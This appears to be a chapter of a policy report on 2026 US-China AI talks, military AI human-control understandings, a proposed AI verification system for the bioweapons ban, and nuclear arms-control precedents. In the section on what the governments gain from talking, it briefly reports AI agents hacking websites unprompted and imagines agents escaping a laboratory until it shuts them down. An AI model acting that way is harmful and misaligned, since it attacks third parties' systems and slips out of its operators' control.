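The talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments promised a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange that autumn.

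Each government published its own account of the talks, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and expected it "in November". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text used "AI". Although the name matters little, the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government describes what the leaders agreed.

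The two governments did not define an incident, say who would answer a warning or set a deadline for sending one. They accepted no inspections and no limits on models, chips or weapons. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). The Trump administration rejects that role for the UN, so direct talks are one of the few formats that both governments accept.

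### Why the Treasury leads

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads for China. They held the first session around 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations and promised to follow up through the same mechanism.

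The Chinese foreign ministry does not seem to be in charge either. When a reporter asked in October when the new dialogue would first meet, the ministry's spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

No public account of the talks mentions Thomas DiNanno or his arms control staff. They may have advised Bessent privately, but the only American officials named in these accounts are from the Treasury and the trade representative's office. Safety advocates who hope to influence the talks would therefore do better to approach the Treasury first.

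This arrangement is practical because Bessent and He meet often and can add AI to an existing agenda, but trade can displace AI on that agenda. When they spoke on 6 November, the Chinese account, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covered trade and Beijing's "serious concern" over new American restrictions but did not mention AI.

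The Treasury is also involved in the competition with China. While preparing for talks with Beijing on AI safety, it helped direct the November rule on foreign data centres, which came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The State Department has experience, which the Treasury lacks, with the routines an AI incident channel would need. Its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has a duty officer at all hours, standard message formats and translators. Neither government has said whether the new channel will use the centre.

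### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

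Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) suggested starting with a common scale for AI risks, because governments that disagree on what counts as a serious risk cannot coordinate a response. The two governments would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

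Rules like these would oblige the two governments to use the channel, which would otherwise only give them a way to talk. Neither government had published any such rules by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their officials held the promised exchange. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report from early December, Bessent and He do not appear to have held a separate meeting on AI there, and the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear. United Daily News had reported that the two sides had confirmed a session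 for 27 November, but no account of that session has been found. The only official AI dialogue known to have taken place is therefore the one in New York, before the summit agreement.

### The understanding on military AI

The most important result of the Shenzhen meeting may be an agreement on military AI that neither government has put in writing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, saying Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Unlike the September agreement, this would be a mutual limit on military AI if both governments hold to it.

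The scope of the limit is uncertain even in Bessent's own words, which Frudd (2026) quotes at length in *Bessent*. Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's defence system that chooses which incoming missile to shoot down first is making a military decision, but hardly a major one. A person would have to take part in that choice under the first statement but not under the second.

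"Involved" is just as open to interpretation. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser interpretation, a general could authorise a week of drone attacks and let software choose every target.

The Chinese government has not confirmed Bessent's version. In its account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The account does not specifically mention military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. By contrast, when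 Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower commitment, both governments put it in writing.

Checking compliance would be very difficult. The satellite images used to count missile silos cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or a computer ordered it. Even an accurate record of the approval would not show whether the officer thought about the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement.

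The understanding nevertheless helps to explain why, nine months earlier, the United States refused the A Coruña text, which included a principle of human oversight. If Bessent's account is right, the administration can accept a similar principle from a single rival. It may have objected to joining a text with dozens of governments more than to the principle. Or it may have found an oral understanding easier to accept because it requires so little.

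Trump also described the outcome more warmly than in September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. He now spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. This reason for limiting restraint is more openly commercial than those American diplomats had given at the UN. It concerns the total value of AI companies, and foreign sales account for only part of that value.

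### What the two governments gain from talking

A sceptic would say the talks mainly give the two presidents something to announce. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A promise to discuss AI is easier for them to make than a concession on chips or Taiwan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

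The record of other crisis channels supports the sceptic. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a telephone line for crises.

On the hopeful view, both governments fear an accident that looks like an attack. Earlier in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone ordering it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not planned an attack.

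If a Chinese electricity company detected an intrusion from an American laboratory's servers, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. Washington could send the network addresses of the AI agents responsible, the time they escaped and the time the laboratory shut them down. Chinese engineers could check these details against their own logs, so the message would be useful even if Beijing did not trust Washington.

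A government could also use the same channel to present a deliberate attack as an accident. Detailed technical evidence would make this harder but would reveal how the laboratory's systems work. Each government would also need its companies to report incidents promptly, because it can only report what it knows. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has called for mandatory incident reporting and wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident, Free Press Journal reports.

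Talks can also serve a government that wants to stay ahead in AI. Former American officials argue that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. Bessent sees no contradiction between talking and competing, because he thinks keeping a person involved in major military operations has nothing to do with competition.

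### The proposal to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, although his diplomats rejected UN work on AI itself a month later.

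The convention, in force since 1975, forbids governments to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no organisation like the one that verifies the ban on chemical weapons. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members are also supposed to report each year on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not, and nobody routinely checks the reports. The Soviet Union exploited this weakness to run a vast secret weapons programme after it joined.

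Governments spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected it, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection is hard to answer, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence within hours.

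Trump did not explain how AI would help. One plausible system would combine satellite images, scientific papers, equipment purchases and the members' annual reports to find patterns that analysts would miss. For example, it might flag a supposed vaccine plant that buys far more growth medium than its output requires, or whose scientists have suddenly stopped publishing.

Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms, because weapons programmes are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 laboratories were working on weapons, a system that detected nine of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce nine correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Only about one flagged laboratory in 12 would be working on weapons. Somebody would have to visit the laboratories to find out which, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. Governments would still have to agree to inspections,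 even if AI could identify which laboratories to inspect first.

Trust would be another problem. If an American model flagged a country as cheating, that country would suspect Washington of having designed the model to produce that result. Publishing the model and its data would help ease this suspicion but would also show cheats which patterns to avoid. Negotiators would have to decide how much of the system to share and how strong its evidence must be before anyone acts on it, much as American and Soviet diplomats argued in 1963 over the number of inspections.

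The convention falls within DiNanno's responsibilities, and the proposal fits his demand for verifiable agreements. The public record shows little of what State's arms control officials have done with the idea, apart from the brief American claim in the First Committee that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. No design, budget or draft agreement appears to be public, so the system is best treated as a presidential proposal rather than a programme.

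The proposal would use AI to enforce the bioweapons ban but would not limit AI itself. A country could pass every check and still build any model it liked or give AI control of its missiles. Monitoring laboratories also would not reveal a person at home asking a model how to make a pathogen. Preventing that would require limits on the models or their users.

Work on the system could still help people who want to verify agreements about AI. It would give arms control officials experience with machine-generated evidence, and would require AI researchers and diplomats to work together, as Fujimoto and Benz recommend.

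### How far an administration seeking advantage will negotiate

The Trump administration has discussed AI risks with China and offered to strengthen a treaty that binds the United States, which contradicts the claim that an administration seeking advantage will not negotiate at all. Both cases are consistent with the narrower claim that it negotiates when an agreement would leave the American lead intact. An incident channel does not slow any American laboratory. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so enforcing the ban would not deprive it of a weapon it wants.

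The next few months could show whether the talks are more than symbolic. Written definitions, named offices in each government and regular test messages would be modest signs of progress, since officials do not usually build procedures for a channel they don't plan to use. Much stronger evidence would be one government warning the other about an embarrassing incident before the other found out. For the understanding on military AI, the equivalent would be a text that both governments publish, followed by changes in their armed forces' rules. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September, will need such rules anyway.

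The US–China tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses and the AI talks continue, both governments probably value the talks for their own sake, but if the talks stop too, they were probably a by-product of the trade negotiations.

A simpler test of the biological weapons proposal is whether the United States would let the system examine American laboratories. The Bush administration refused comparable scrutiny in 2001. If the United States held a trial at one of its biodefence sites, with foreign experts watching, it would show that it is now willing to accept the verification it wants for other countries.

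## Nuclear energy as an earlier case of promotion and restraint together

All the AI cases since January 2025 occurred under one president, so they are not enough to show whether export promotion weakens restraint. The nuclear energy record is longer and covers presidents of both parties. From the 1950s the United States helped other countries acquire reactors and fuel, and it also negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. The two efforts sometimes supported each other and sometimes conflicted, and Congress twice reorganised the agencies responsible for them.

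### Supply in return for inspection

President Dwight Eisenhower set out the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He described the danger of nuclear war and the potential uses of nuclear technology in medicine, farming and electricity generation. He proposed an international agency to promote these uses, according to the University of Vienna's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech, 1953*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

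The founding Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines promotion and restraint in a single article. The agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. A government that wants help with a project must promise not to use that help militarily and must accept safeguards, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). Safeguards are inspections and other checks on whether a country is keeping its promise. The agency can also apply them to a deal between two countries if both ask, under the treaty text published by the United Nations, so an American reactor sale could come with international inspectors.

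The checks resemble a financial audit. A reactor's operator records how much uranium goes in and how much spent fuel comes out. Inspectors count and measure the fuel, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a country can separate chemically and use in a bomb, so missing fuel is a warning. Inspectors can alert other governments, but they cannot stop a government from taking the fuel.

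Buyers let suppliers see inside their nuclear programmes in exchange for technology that the buyers could not easily develop themselves. Promotion helped restraint because few governments would have admitted inspectors without getting something in return. But the bargain restrained only the buyers, since the United States did not have to give up any weapons to sell reactors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 partly corrected this imbalance. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though without a deadline. Holum, the last director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, writes in his 2005 article *Looking Back* that all five recognised nuclear powers repeated their promise in 1995 as part of the bargain that made the treaty permanent.

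### India's reactor and the 1974 test

Canada agreed in 1955 to provide India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed to run. CIRUS started up in July 1960 and produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Canada and the United States made these deals with India before the IAEA existed. The safeguards were weak, and the two countries relied mainly on India's word. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a declassified State Department cable by Schneider, reports that India agreed in 1956 that the heavy water would go toward research into and the use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes".

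The two governments then disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. At the time, engineers in several countries were interested in using nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals. Indian nuclear officials insisted that they could use the plutonium for a "peaceful nuclear explosion", Firstpost reports. In 1970 the State Department told India that nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test, and that setting one off would break their agreements. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

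India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The test surprised Washington, partly because the Nixon administration had paid little attention to India's programme, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The White House was preoccupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, and placed little value on the NPT. In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned that India could probably hide its test preparations because the United States was not looking very hard.

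The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that promotion displaces restraint. American and Canadian help made the plutonium possible, but the declassified record does not show officials ignoring the danger to protect sales. They were occupied with other issues, and the president did not consider the spread of nuclear weapons a priority.

The risk of losing foreign supplies did not stop India either, although the intelligence bureau had listed it among the reasons India might hold back. Canada cut off fuel and equipment after the test, but the Soviet Union replaced them, so one supplier acting alone could not leave India without supplies. Moscow had tried to discourage the test and was careful to sell India only technology under safeguards, but it valued good relations with India too much to criticise the test afterwards.

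### Tighter conditions after the test

The supplier countries responded by coordinating their rules. Canada and the United States were founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, an account by the Canadian peace group Artistes pour la Paix. The Soviet Union was also a founding member. Common rules made it harder for a buyer to avoid one supplier's conditions by going to another, and they worked better because the group included America's main rival.

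Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Safeguards had often covered only the items that a foreign supplier provided, so a country could buy one reactor under inspection, learn from running it, and build a second without inspection. The act required "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied the equipment. *42 USC 2157* made these safeguards a condition of continued U.S. nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. To give buyers time to adjust, Congress applied the rule only to export applications filed at least 18 months after the act, or to first shipments at least 24 months after it.

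*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, an academic thesis, says the act was unpopular abroad because the United States had imposed it alone. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* that the act's short-term effect on building an international framework had been limited, and recommended changes to win wider acceptance. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*, a reference article, says full-scope safeguards did not catch every violator, citing violations in Iraq and North Korea that came to light in the 1990s, but still considers these safeguards the best means available.

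The United States eventually made an exception for India, approving a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2008 although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Congress let the president waive the usual conditions, but first required him to report on India's plan to put its civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to *22 USC 8003*. The safeguards did not cover India's military facilities. In 2008, Sharon Squassoni of the Carnegie Endowment called the 1978 act's objectives "timeless and in no danger of being achieved soon".

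The rules lasted three decades, through several administrations that wanted to sell reactors, but were then set aside for a country that the United States wanted as a partner.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power at home and regulate its safety. Critics argued that it usually put promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

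Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, according to an official NRC history. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) shows that the AEC had $386 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors in the 1974 fiscal year, of which $54 million, or 14 per cent, went to regulation. Regulation's share had been 4 per cent in 1969. Promotion had not stopped regulation from growing, but regulation had started from almost nothing and was not keeping up with the industry.

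The most damaging episode concerned emergency cooling. If a pipe bursts and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system is supposed to flood the core before it melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated model nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The unexpected result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents, though it did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and in other ways.

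The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was seeking President Nixon's support for a new reactor type, the fast breeder, and utilities were complaining about slow licensing. It had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder programme. The regulatory staff took the tests seriously and quickly issued new cooling requirements, but the NRC's history concludes that the commission's haste lent credibility to the charge that it cared more about promotion than safety.

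Other disputes were less clear-cut. The AEC refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, saying that the law limited it to radiation hazards, and the courts agreed. But the AEC also opposed bills to give it that power unless they covered coal and oil plants too, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive.

James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman in 1971, told an industry audience that the agency would no longer fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles" and should act as a referee. He also said the growth of nuclear power depended on public confidence, which was a commercial reason for stricter regulation. By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation, according to the NRC.

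The Senate committee described the split as a response to criticism of a "basic conflict" between the AEC's two roles. It also thought a separate regulator would need its own experts. The original bill would have left the new commission dependent on the development agency and outside contractors for safety research, so the committee gave it a research staff of its own. President Gerald Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

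The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took money from safety research and withheld bad news to protect a project it was promoting. This is probably the clearest case in the nuclear record of promotion crowding out safety. The closest AI parallel is the Commerce Department, which promotes AI exports, licenses chips and houses the centre that tests advanced models. The State Department does not regulate American AI companies, so the AEC's history is less relevant to it.

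### How the arms control agency became part of State

State's own history is more relevant. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as a separate advocate for restraint. Its director could take a disagreement to the president without first persuading the Secretary of State.

This independence mattered in the 1960s, when ACDA supported the NPT and State opposed it. According to Holum, State was siding with friendly countries that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. If ACDA had been an office inside State, the Secretary could have settled the argument before the president heard it.

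After the Cold War, many in Washington thought a separate arms control agency was no longer necessary. In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Tierney (1995) argued that the main treaties were already in place and other departments could do much of the remaining work better. He cited a 1992 finding by the State Department's inspector general that the agency had lost ground to other agencies. Foreign Relations Committee chairman Senator Jesse Helms called the agency and its mission "Cold War relics".

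Like Helms, Secretaries of State Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright wanted the State Department to absorb ACDA, according to the Arms Control Association's *'Not with a bang but a whimper'*. Helms then made the merger a condition for the Senate's consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The Clinton administration arguably made a good trade, giving up an agency for a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons and has inspectors.

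The 250-person agency closed on 1 April 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999). John Holum, its director, defended the merger, saying it might be a product of ACDA's success because arms control had become more central to foreign policy, according to the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1999). He had also negotiated protections under which the new under secretary for arms control, the post that DiNanno now holds, would be a senior adviser to the president and could still take disagreements beyond the Secretary.

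By 2013 Holum had changed his mind. He wrote in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that the direct line to the president had "withered away" and that many technical experts had retired or left in frustration. State preferred to promote generalist diplomats, who usually rotate after about three years, over the civil servants who knew the weapons and the treaties. In 2006 the department also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which left both subjects with fewer senior posts. Arms control later regained its own bureau, but Rubio merged the two again in July 2025.

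Holum's main example is the nuclear agreement with India. While American diplomats negotiated it between 2005 and 2007, State's nonproliferation experts objected that it would make the NPT look like a tool against adversaries, with exceptions for friends. They lost the argument inside the department, which wanted closer ties with India, and they no longer had an independent route to the White House. Holum concedes that the president would almost certainly have approved the deal anyway, but he thinks stronger advocacy for restraint might have improved its terms, for example by getting India to commit to eventually eliminating its nuclear weapons.

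Holum ran ACDA, so he is not a neutral judge, and parts of his own account weigh against blaming the merger for everything. He writes that the George W. Bush administration disliked formal arms control and neglected the offices responsible for it. Under Barack Obama, the same merged department negotiated New START with Russia. Independence also had not protected ACDA from Senator Helms's hostility. By 1997 all four of its assistant director posts were vacant, and Holum expected Helms to block any nominees.

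The president's policy therefore seems to have mattered more than how the offices were organised, though organisation still affects who can object. ACDA could tell a president that State was wrong about the NPT, but nobody in the arms control office had comparable standing when the Political Declaration lapsed in 2025. Helberg and DiNanno work for the same Secretary, who can settle any dispute between sales and restraint without the president hearing of it.

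### What carries over to AI

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear equipment. Inspectors could count them, and a supplier could require inspection as a condition of sale, as nuclear suppliers did. American export packages already include security conditions, but not international inspection.

Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting fuel rods. A reactor's fuel changes physically as the reactor runs, so inspectors can check the operator's records against measurements. A chip looks the same whether it was used to train a weather model or a model that finds targets. Inspectors would have to rely on computer logs, which the operator might falsify, or on monitoring devices that both sides trust.

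The comparison is weaker still for model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model. An audit can detect stolen plutonium because less remains in the store, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The thief can also make more copies at almost no cost, whereas India needed a working reactor and years of effort to produce its plutonium. For open-weight models, there may be no sale at which to set conditions.

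Companies that sell remote access to AI models have more power over their customers than nuclear exporters had. Canada could stop sending fuel to India, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer within minutes, and can see what the customer asks the model to do. This control also gives buyers more reason to look for another supplier, as former American officials warned after the Anthropic order of June 2026. Buyers could then turn to Chinese open-weight models, as India turned to Soviet supplies.

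Full-scope safeguards would be especially hard to copy for AI. A country has few enough nuclear sites to declare them all, but AI runs in offices, in hospitals and on phones, so a condition covering all of a buyer's AI would be far too intrusive. A more practical version would cover only large data centres, whoever made their chips.

The dispute over "peaceful" explosions is easier to learn from. India and the United States signed the same text and found out more than a decade later that they disagreed about what it allowed. Recent AI texts also leave terms undefined, including "trusted" systems, "misuse" and humans being "involved" in military decisions. A supplier that wants to forbid a use should name it before delivery, while the buyer still needs something from the supplier.

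An AI equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would need China as a member, because China can supply both chips and models to buyers that reject American conditions. The Soviet Union joined the nuclear group during the Cold War because it too feared the spread of nuclear weapons. China might similarly want to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from terrorists or unstable neighbours. Pax Silica cannot be that group in its present form, since its members are trying to reduce their dependence on China.

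## Whether export promotion displaced restraint

The nuclear record shows that one government can both promote and restrain a technology for decades, but it doesn't explain why American AI diplomacy changed after January 2025. The three explanations for that change lead to different predictions, which can be checked against the AI cases.

If export promotion displaced restraint, restraint should have declined after promotion grew. Staff, money or senior officials' time should have moved from arms control to sales, and officials should have mentioned sales when they refused limits. If one presidential policy caused both the growth in promotion and the decline in restraint, both should have begun when the president took office, and restraint should have declined even where American companies had nothing to sell. If promotion and restraint can coexist, some officials or partner governments should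 be pursuing both.

More than one explanation can be true, because coexistence concerns whether a department can pursue both promotion and restraint, while common cause concerns why this one changed. The evidence on military AI favours a common cause. Crowding out has more support on civilian AI rules, though even there promotion seems to have spread an existing policy rather than created it.

### Which came first

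US efforts at restraint weakened before the State Department received its export tasks in July 2025. In February, the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's joint statement on AI. A second plenary of the Political Declaration was due around March and apparently never took place.

Paris and the missed plenary came before export promotion began, even if its start is dated to May 2025, when the administration agreed to large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Even if some of the declaration's work continued into the summer, it is hard to see why officials would have dropped it to make room for an export program that did not yet exist.

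The later refusals are less informative because they would be expected whether export promotion crowded out restraint or the promotion and the refusals had a common cause. The United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI in November 2025, refused the A Coruña text in February 2026 and stayed away from the Geneva meeting in June. By then export promotion was under way, and the same president was in office.

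Autumn 2026 is a better test of whether more promotion meant less restraint. Paraguay became the 26th signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration in October, according to The Hans India's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*, and the Commerce Department designated its first 33 export consortia in November. Over the same period, the administration also took steps toward restraint. It agreed to AI talks with Beijing, allowed a compromise on autonomous weapons in Geneva and, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, reached an understanding with China on human involvement in military decisions.

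This recovery was small, and the Treasury led the talks with China. The simpler explanation for the Treasury's role is that Bessent was already negotiating with the Chinese on trade. Export promotion could instead have filled the State Department's time and pushed work on restraint to another department.

Before 2025, the State Department promoted American AI abroad and worked on the technology's risks at the same time. In September 2024, the month of the second summit on military AI, it was working with AI companies to widen access to the technology abroad. The software industry association SIIA praised this partnership for bringing together hundreds of millions of dollars in resources, including $120 million from Google for AI education and training. Later that year, State and Commerce co-hosted the first meeting of a network of government AI safety institutes. The network announced the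 results of its first joint testing exercise and a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The partnership helped American companies reach new users and did not stop the department from working on risk. This is only a mild test of whether export promotion and restraint can coexist, however, because paying for training is not the same as closing a sale.

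All the evidence since January 2025 comes from one administration. A later president who keeps the export program but wants shared principles on military AI would provide a stronger test. If American diplomats then return to negotiating such principles, the earlier president's policy was the main thing that had stopped them. If they can't because embassies and senior officials are too busy with sales, the case that export promotion crowds out arms control will be much stronger.

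### Budgets and staff

The State Department's published budgets do not show a transfer from arms control to export promotion, but they are not detailed enough to rule one out. A single budget line covers the functional bureaus, which handle subjects such as economics or arms control rather than regions. The White House (2026) requested $868 million for this line in fiscal year 2027, up from $630 million in the U.S. government request for 2026.

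The 38 per cent increase is hard to interpret because the department has absorbed work from USAID, the former foreign aid agency, which may account for much of the rise. The budget line also does not show how much goes to the economic bureaus under Jacob Helberg or the arms control bureaus under Thomas DiNanno. Staffing figures for the two groups of bureaus would be a better guide, but no public breakdown has been found.

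Secretary of State Marco Rubio's 2025 reorganisation merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. He describes it in the U.S. Department of State's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) as a department-wide reform that removed overlapping functions and streamlined the workforce. Such a reform can weaken arms control without moving any staff into export promotion.

The $250 million fund, the largest known sum for Pax Silica, is foreign assistance, which is separate from the money that pays for diplomats. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of the fund Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking platform that would start in Panama, although the public listing gave the total funding as $0. By mid-November,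 Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm any award. If the department has spent little of this money, little of it can have come from arms control. But the department also pays for nonproliferation work abroad from foreign assistance, so export promotion and arms control could compete for money later.

In the statement that opens the budget document, Rubio calls American economic dominance "a central component of foreign policy" but mentions neither arms control nor AI exports. The same budget would cut American contributions to international organisations from about $1.39 billion to $292 million. A cut this broad fits a general presidential policy better than a contest between two offices that work on AI.

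Senior officials could have shifted time from arms control to sales without the change appearing in a budget. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau visited Paraguay days before it joined Pax Silica. The visit focused on security cooperation and American investment, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026). Such a trip serves several purposes, so it does not show that sales displaced arms control. The instructions embassies receive before these meetings would be better evidence, because they would show whether military AI was dropped from the agenda as sales were added.

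### The reasons officials gave

The United States did not mention sales when it explained its 2025 vote against the resolution on military AI. That omission alone is weak evidence that sales did not motivate the vote, but defence documents from the following months suggest a broader reason.

Just Security reports that the administration's National Defense Strategy dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and that President Trump has said he does not "need international law". A government with these views might well have refused the A Coruña text even if it had no AI companies to promote.

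Trump came closest to giving a commercial reason in November 2026, when he said he did not want safety regulation to destroy trillions of dollars of value. But a rule that applied only inside the United States could also do that, so his remark was not specifically about exports.

Officials give commercial reasons for opposing limits on civilian AI, which is the best evidence in the AI record that export promotion displaced restraint. The July 2025 executive order directs the State Department to analyse foreign regulations that could make American products less competitive, so opposing some limits is part of the department's export work. Helberg argued against restriction at a summit about supply chains and trade.

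Even so, Vice President J.D. Vance had made much the same argument in Paris five months before the order. With export promotion, permanent staff could make it in regular meetings with foreign governments. That probably spread the argument further than a speech could, and may make the position harder for a later president to reverse.

### Counting the partners that did both

Export promotion could also weaken restraint abroad if joining a commercial coalition such as Pax Silica makes governments less willing to accept limits. In that case, few of its members would be likely to have endorsed the A Coruña principles on military AI. The Spanish foreign ministry's REAIM page lists the 45 endorsers, which can be checked against Pax Silica's members.

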